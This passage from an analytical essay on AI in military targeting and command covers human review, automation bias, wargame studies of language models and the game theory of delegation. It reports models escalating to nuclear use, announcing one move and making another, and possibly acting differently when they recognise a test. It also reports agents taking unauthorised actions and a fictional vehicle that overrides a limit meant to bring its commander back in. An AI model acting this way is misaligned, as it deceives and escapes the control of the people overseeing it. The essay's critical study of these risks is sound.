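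Careless approval can also damage the software. The Cipher Brief points out that reviewers' decisions can serve as feedback for training the model. If an officer approves everything and the developers treat her approvals as correct answers, they will train the model to repeat its mistakes.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving the operators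 more involvement and control.

Crews were trained this way because hesitating over a real ballistic missile may leave no time to stop it. But in 2003 many friendly aircraft were flying and Iraq fired few missiles, so even a small rate of false classifications was dangerous. The Tornado's crew died even though the people operating the battery could have held fire.

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the USS Vincennes had made roughly the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. SIPRI,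 as described earlier, says only that Aegis showed the correct flight data. If SIPRI is right, the crew's mistake was more a failure to take in that data than a rejection of the system's judgement.

In either version, general advice about trust would not have prevented both disasters. Telling crews to trust the software less might have saved the Tornado, but not the airliner. The Patriot crew needed other evidence about what they were shooting at, while the Vincennes officers already had the evidence and needed a display that was hard to misread under stress.

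### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system drew its target lists for Gaza from large databases of suspected combatants. According to reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, summarised by The Cipher Brief, junior operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and could not meaningfully check the lists at that pace. The Israeli army disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that its analysts examine each target independently.

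Kahn and colleagues consider the most widely repeated detail, that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before an attack.

If they are right, longer reviews might not have helped much. Suppose the rules allow an attack when the evidence gives a 90 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, and 1,000 names just meet that standard. About 100 of the men are not fighters. A reviewer could spend 14 minutes on each name and correctly find that every one meets the standard. The most important decision is then the choice of 90 per cent, which somebody made before she saw any names. If +972's account is right, more time would be a remedy. Both explanations could also be true, since a commander who accepts more doubt may also demand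 a faster pace.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Researchers have identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Human Rights Watch reports that Iranian authorities gave a total of at least 175 deaths.

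Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest version of their account. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military site.

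Before the attack, staff at US Central Command entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory. Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

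*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nobody has established that AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The false classification was also years old and remained in place because nobody corrected the record.

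The officials blame the way people used the software. They say some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be true. If staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked the site, they made an error of omission, which could have happened without a software malfunction.

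The published accounts leave out how long anyone looked at this target and what the reviewers saw on their screens. They also can't show whether a slower process would have spared the school. An analyst who spent an hour copying the same database entry by hand would have made the same mistake, but she would have had more chances to open a satellite image, where she could have recognised a football pitch in a few seconds.

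Amnesty International argues that AI magnifies the risk of such failures. That is plausible when software can turn an old record into a recommended target within minutes, although equally fast software could check every record on the list for signs of a school.

UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon's report could still change the account of AI's role, but in October officials were planning to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

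### Experiments on automation bias

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple targeting task. The sample covered the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, along with city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each one was friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. They practised five times and then did five easier rounds and five harder ones.

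In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People were especially likely to switch when the source was supposedly well tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were better calibrated. This pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

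In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparisons use only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
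| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The cadets switched more often when the source was supposedly well tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it wasn't (4.6 per cent), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

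These results count against the idea that soldiers will inevitably do whatever a machine recommends. The paper acknowledges that they don't show military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

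The last row of the table is less reliable. The paper concludes from it that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 easier rounds would have included it. The paper's comparison uses 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice, so the true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower.

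Real reviewers also work in harder conditions. Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software usually sees its recommendation first. Participants also did ten rounds rather than hundreds. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it provides no evidence about how often people would fail to question a target because the software raised no alarm, which is the mistake officials describe at Minab.

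### Ways to make review useful

One remedy is to give reviewers fewer cases. If software settled 9,800 of 10,000 recommendations and passed on the other 200, two reviewers would have 864 seconds for each, as much time as ten reviewers had for each of 1,000. But somebody has to choose the 200, and if the software passes on only the cases it rates as uncertain, reviewers never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. It would be safer to choose cases by the harm a mistake could do, so that a reviewer sees every building where people might live or study, even if the database lists it as a barracks with high confidence.

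A random sample of the remaining cases could reveal unexpected faults. If a fault affects 2 per cent of recommendations, a sample of 100 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one affected case (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, and by then other strikes may have gone ahead. Defenders of human control would also object that nobody decides on most of the 9,800. The force could answer that objection only by dropping those targets or leaving them until reviewers are free.

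Extra time does little good if the reviewer looks only at the information the software has already used. Suppose two checks each miss one mistake in ten. Together they miss only one in 100 if they fail independently, but they may still miss one in ten if both rely on the same faulty database. At Minab, a recent satellite image would have been independent evidence, but a second look at the database entry would not.

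Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to a person familiar with the work, the feature had already caught some anomalies. It would have helped at Minab only if it had searched outside the main database, because the analyst's note about the site was stored elsewhere.

According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get people to think critically about the software's output and check it independently. An army could do this by hiding the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view, as in the aircraft experiment. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for targets where a mistake would kill many civilians. Adding an explanation to the screen is easier, but explanations that are too simple or too demanding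 can increase misplaced trust.

A time floor would lock the "approve" button for a set period, such as five minutes. Two reviewers could then approve no more than 576 targets a day, however many the software recommended. This would protect a careful reviewer from a commander who wanted faster approvals. It couldn't make a bored reviewer pay attention, and a warship's crew with 13 seconds to respond couldn't use it.

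Test cases with known answers would show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports use a similar test, inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If an army planted 50 false targets and a reviewer rejected 30, her estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. The tests would also keep mistakes common enough that she continued to expect them.

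The testers would have to mix valid targets with the false ones, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The false targets would need to be as plausible as an old database entry for a naval compound, and the software would have to withdraw them whether or not the reviewer approved them. A unit whose reviewers caught hardly any of the false targets could no longer claim that they were making the decisions.

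### Commanding the mission instead of each shot

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose moving the human decision to an earlier point. Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control", which the paper defines as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. Under meaningful human command, a commander sets the purpose of a mission, its limits and the risk she will accept, and the machine determines how to carry out the mission. Their proposal is based on mission command, the modern form of von Moltke's practice of giving officers general directives. S. K. Devitt's earlier version of the idea was inspired by the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care.

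The paper illustrates the proposal with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander decides to send him to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle. The software offers her three routes. She chooses the one that is partly under trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

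A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the change when she finally hears of it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

The commander in this story makes a few decisions that she understands well, such as how to weigh the soldier's life against the danger of discovery, instead of approving thousands of small ones in 17 seconds each. Unlike constant supervision, this arrangement also keeps working when the enemy jams the radio.

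But the vehicle passed a limit that was meant to bring the commander back into the decision, and the paper presents this as good initiative. That is reasonable when the alternative is to let a wounded man die beside a fallen tree. An armed drone that did the same could attack a target outside the approved area because nobody answered the radio. The Pentagon's 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons that lost contact, described earlier, was meant to prevent something similar. A commander would therefore have to state which limits the machine may relax when it loses contact and which it may never relax. For weapons, the second group should probably include every limit on what they may attack.

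The proposal also depends on the machine interpreting her instructions as she meant them. Hepworth and colleagues admit that research on shared understanding has measured only how well people understand machines. Nobody has properly defined a machine's understanding of a person, let alone measured it. They call for realistic joint training, certification and constant two-way communication, but the rescue is fictional, so it provides no evidence that these would be enough.

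Meaningful human command would not by itself have prevented the strike on Minab. The planners wanted to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces, and the database listed the school as one of the Guard's facilities. A machine that faithfully followed that intent would have attacked the school unless someone had also required a check of the building's current use.

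## How language models behave in command

A commander who gives software a goal instead of an order depends on the choices the software makes without instruction. If those choices are bad, delegation only produces bad results sooner. Language models are natural candidates for this work because they accept goals in plain English. Researchers have studied their choices mainly by having them play wargames.

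In a typical game, a program sends the model a description of a crisis and a menu of actions, which may range from opening talks to launching nuclear missiles. The model writes out some reasoning and picks from the menu. The program works out the consequences, adds them to the description and sends everything back for the next turn. The model usually plays a national leader or a leader's adviser, so the games test the broadest form of delegation.

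### The games of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated games in which copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a country could take up to three of 27 actions and also send messages. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games from a peaceful start, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

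The researchers scored each action by its severity. A peace offer scored −2, posturing 4, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Every model escalated initially, and none significantly calmed the situation over the 14 days. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7 per cent.

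Under this scoring, 30 peace offers cancel out one nuclear attack, so a moderate average doesn't rule one out. The scores also jumped suddenly, in some games by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict the jumps.

The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and, separately, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which each played 80 games per version of the scenario. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first advise the president on when to fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players recommend what to do next.

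The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon do the targeting, but they weren't simply more aggressive, since all three models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did.

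GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, a result that bears directly on command by intent. Those priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Firing more often may be a defensible reading of these priorities, but it could surprise a president who had asked to avoid escalation.

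### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Those models are obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also have successors by now. The three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne measured escalation by giving each option a number, such as 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic strike and 1,000 for all-out war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers.

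| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which it reached 450 or more | Chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Never |

(The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games in which the scenario set a final turn. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. All six of its wins came in the eight deadline games, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games. The deadline games used different scenarios, though, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

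The deadline in this game meant that a side losing near the end could not recover later. It did not shorten the time for each decision, since GPT-5.2 had as long to compute its last move as its first. The result is still a warning for anyone testing military software, because a model that shows restraint through months of open-ended exercises may not do so in a war where defeat is one day away.

Claude's announcements were also least reliable at high levels of escalation, when they mattered most. Its action matched its announcement 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. A rival who had learned to trust its announcements in minor disputes would misjudge it in a serious one, much as human players in RAND's wargame misjudged a machine's odd blockade.

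Two of the most alarming results need qualification. Payne reports that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, but he counts any move at 450 or above, which includes strategic threats. In one game Claude chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, but the rules discouraged them, because whichever side chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

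All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a move with a more severe one. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. It described the strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited", which might have reassured an officer who read only that explanation.

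### Tests on other recent models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions instead of running games. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios with real countries in the leading role, and collected 380,560 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

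This looks far milder than the results of Payne's games, partly because a model has many chances to escalate in each game. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independent of other turns, it would use them at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games (1 − 0.98¹¹). But GPT-5.2 reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in every deadline game, so the number of turns can't explain the whole gap. His scoring rules, and scenarios in which a restrained side lost, probably explain much of the rest.

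The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser should take them into account.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of business students in four exercises. Three were geopolitical, covering the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about an American wildfire. In the opening round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the next round of the geopolitical exercises, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each choice had three to six options, so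 picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Like the models, the students chose more severe actions in the second round. A rising severity score in a wargame is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model unless people have played the same game for comparison.

### Different answers to the same question

Two systems can be equally aggressive on average but differ in how consistently they behave. Suppose each recommends a strike in 10 per cent of crises. One does so whenever a ship crosses a certain line, so testers can find the pattern and a commander can forbid it. The other has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a strike in any crisis. If testers ran one crisis five times on the second system, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that it never recommended a strike. If 20 ships with the same software later met that crisis separately, the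 chance of at least one strike recommendation would be about 88 per cent.

Current models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. More consistent models are not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

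Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how readily the model picks a less probable next token. At zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same text should produce the same answer. But two reports of a real crisis will rarely use the same words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five older models write their own recommendations for a Taiwan crisis instead of choosing from a menu. With the temperature at zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change most models' answers more than random sampling had.

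An army could use inconsistency as a warning by running the model five times at once, on differently worded versions of the same report, and sending the case to an officer whenever the answers differ. If the answers agreed as often as Jensen and colleagues found, officers would see 57 per cent of cases. They would not see the other 43 per cent, which would include any mistake the model makes every time.

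### Reducing escalation with simple changes

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because users without technical training can make them escalate less. They repeated the peaceful version of the eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran it ten times for each change they tested.

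At a temperature of 1, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut the score by 38 per cent, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Changing the prompt also reduced the score. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28 per cent, and asking for thoughts on de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

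These are large effects for such easy changes, and they undermine any claim that escalation is built into language models. But the countries still escalated, though less than before. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave way on everything would get an excellent score.

The fall in nuclear attacks is harder to judge. There were about six attacks across ten games under the original settings, and none with the de-escalation prompt. If all six came from two games, there would be an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing none in ten more games under the original settings.

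Wording can also make nuclear answers more common. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. Frightened headquarters staff would probably write such sentences without meaning to influence the model.

### What a menu leaves out

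A wargame can show that a model is capable of a certain mistake and whether a deadline or a new prompt makes the mistake more common, but not how often it would occur in war, because that depends on the crises, the rules and the actions the model can choose from.

The list of options alone can change the result. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and propose something else. The models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser could also ask for another satellite pass before recommending anything, but most of these games do not allow this.

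Nothing real is at stake in a war game, although this is also true for human players. A model may also recognise a game from its wording and might then play more boldly, like a character in a thriller, or more cautiously, if its training rewarded good behaviour in tests. Rivera and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. In Payne's game, Claude treated a line of scene-setting as an order, justifying a nuclear threat partly by its "role as aggressor" and by "the instruction" that the opportunity might not come again. This makes the game a weaker forecast of behaviour in war, but a real briefing also contains loose phrases that the writer never meant as orders.

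Menus of actions also can't test whether a system stays within its authority, because the researchers have permitted every action on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in mid-2026 that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Those agents were not commanding forces, and the incidents don't show how often a military system would exceed its orders, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model that chooses moderately from a menu will also respect limits that get in the way of its task. A military would do better to enforce the most important limits outside the model, for example with a launcher that rejects any target beyond the approved area.

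### Steadier than frightened people

Supporters of delegation can fairly object that all these studies tested general-purpose models, not systems that an armed force had trained for command. Software doesn't tire or panic, as the officers of the Vincennes may have. A force can also run it through thousands of simulated crises before using it in a real one, far more than a captain could practise in a career. Training clearly affects how a model behaves, since GPT-4-Base was far more likely than GPT-4 to use nuclear weapons, although the base model also received less information about earlier moves.

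GPT-5.2 fits this view poorly, because its restraint largely disappeared when a deadline made losing final. Payne suspects that training raised the amount of pressure needed to make it escalate but didn't set an absolute limit, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

Fear may also be useful in some decisions. It probably contributed to the Vincennes officers' seeing an attacker that wasn't there, but Payne credits intense fear with shaping how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis. A machine without fear might therefore be better than a person at reading a radar screen but worse at making a government's decisions in a crisis. The wargames can't settle this, because their human players were experts and students in an exercise who faced no real danger.

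To support the claim that a military system would be steadier, its developers would need to:

- give the complete system and experienced officers the same crises and the same time to decide, with the officers under realistic stress
- repeat each crisis with reworded reports, different countries and different deadlines, to see whether the choice changes without good reason
- set the system against rival software whose rules the developers haven't seen, add false sensor readings and accidents, and measure whether each reply is stronger than the blow before it
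- let it wait, refuse or ask a superior, and check that it obeys its limits even when breaking them would help it succeed
- score success in the mission along with restraint
- mix simulated crises into its routine work, so that it can't easily tell a test from an operation.

Ten runs of each crisis would be far too few. A system that makes a catastrophic choice in one crisis out of 1,000 would pass a ten-run test 99 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent crises without a catastrophic choice. Computers can run that many, but no navy could put 3,000 captains through realistic crises for comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.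 Even 3,000 runs without a catastrophic choice would be convincing only if the next real crisis resembled the simulated ones.

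## Whether a rival's programme forces the choice

Even a government that wants those 3,000 test runs may decide it can't wait for them, because it expects a rival to let its own software act first. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised this worry in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, "even if they're bad", than people helped by machines (quoted in Scharre, 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*).

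A common argument is "if the adversary delegates, we must", and the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 uses rivals as a justification in much the same way. The argument depends on three premises: the rival will delegate, delegation will give it a decisive edge over a force whose people still decide, and nothing can hold both sides back. It also assumes that copying the rival is the only possible response. If the rival's software fires quickly but badly, buying decoys might be a better response than delegating.

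Some delegation can be justified without an argument about rivals. A warship has 13 seconds to respond because the missile is fast, so its gun has to fire by itself whether a person or a machine launched the missile. The argument about rivals matters for decisions without a fixed deadline, such as which headquarters to strike and how hard to reply to an attack.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the claim holds. Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, each either restrain themselves, by having a human decide whether to use force, or delegate that decision to software. The table gives Blue's payoffs in two standard games, where higher numbers are better. Red's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

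| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Blue delegates alone | 4 | 3 |
| Blue restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both delegate | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Blue does better by delegating, whatever Red does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Red restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if Red delegates. The same is true for Red, so both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. Blue would delegate even if it knew that Red wouldn't, so a Blue official in this game would be wrong to say "we delegate only because they do".

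In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is now Blue's best outcome, but restraining itself alone is still its worst. If q is the probability that Red restrains itself, Blue's expected payoff is 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from delegation. Restraint is therefore better when q is above one half. If Blue puts q at 60 per cent, restraint has the higher expected payoff, 2.8 against 2.6. If a belligerent speech in Red's capital lowers Blue's estimate to 40 per cent, delegation has the higher payoff, 2.4 against 2.2.

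"If the adversary delegates, we must" fairly describes the stag hunt, but anyone who relies on this argument should also accept that we should hold back if the adversary does.

Two governments are in a stag hunt only if each would rather have nobody automate than be the only one with automated forces. A government that mainly fears a war by mistake may have that preference, while one that plans to seize an island may well prefer to be the only one. Because neither government can see the other's preferences, two governments in a stag hunt may both automate, each assuming that the other would do so regardless.

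This is what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which a state's steps to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre draws on, points out that making a rival less safe isn't bad in itself, because it may deter the rival from attacking. The trouble comes from how the rival responds. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining much.

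The premise that nothing can hold both sides back is weaker if they choose repeatedly, as rivals do in peacetime. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each side restrains itself until the other delegates, and then delegates permanently. If Blue values each round at a fraction d of the round before, lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − d) and delegating at once is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when d is one half or more. If Red needs two rounds to notice and respond, Blue receives the payoff of 4 twice, and d has to be at least 0.71. Noticing may take a long time, because a force can change a system's authority by editing a settings file, and satellite images would not show the change.

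### Adding the cost of accidents

Both games leave out the risk that the software will make a terrible mistake. Suppose delegating carries an expected loss of 1.5 from accidents, such as a 15 per cent chance of an accident with a loss of 10. If Blue bears the whole loss from its own accidents, restraint becomes the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for Blue in the prisoner's dilemma | No accidents | Each side bears its own accident cost of 1.5 | Half of each side's cost falls on the other |
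|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue delegates alone | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Blue restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both delegate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the full cost of delegation subtracted, Blue gets 3 by holding back and 2.5 by delegating if Red holds back. If Red delegates, Blue gets 1 by holding back and 0.5 by delegating. Any cost above 1 makes holding back the better choice, because delegation improves Blue's result by exactly 1 before the cost is subtracted, whatever Red does. Blue should then keep its officers in the loop even if it is certain that Red has removed its own.

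In the last column, part of the harm from each side's accidents falls on its rival. Blue loses only 0.75 from its own accidents, so delegating is worthwhile again. If Red delegates, Blue also loses 0.75 from Red's accidents, whether or not Blue delegates too. Both sides therefore delegate and get 0.5 each, down from 2 in the original game. When each side's accidents do 1.5 of harm in total, this happens whenever more than a third of that harm falls on the other side.

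Real accidents differ in who bears the harm. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the harm fell on the United States and an ally. If a swarm attacks the wrong ship in a disputed strait, the rival bears much of the harm at first. The rival may then retaliate, leaving Blue with a larger share of the harm than it expected.

A flash war is different because it takes two automated forces. Suppose that a side loses nothing by delegating alone, but that each side loses 1.5 if both delegate. Blue then gets 4 if only it delegates. If Red has already delegated, Blue gets 0.5 by delegating too and 1 by holding back, so the rival's programme is a reason for restraint. But in this game, a variant of chicken, each side also has a reason to delegate first and make sure that the other knows it.

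Nobody can calculate these losses accurately for a new weapon. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, whose four crashes during development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which accounted for nearly 32 per cent of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. A programme office that estimates the loss at 0.5 when it is really 1.5 will delegate by mistake.

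Scharre worries that competition will make this worse by causing a "race to the bottom" on safety. The Osprey programme is only indirect evidence for that, because its manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. But it does show that an armed force can cut tests even without a race.

### The race to the precipice

In the games above, each side's accident cost is fixed, but in practice a government can lower it by testing more, at the price of finishing later. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five variables:

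- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
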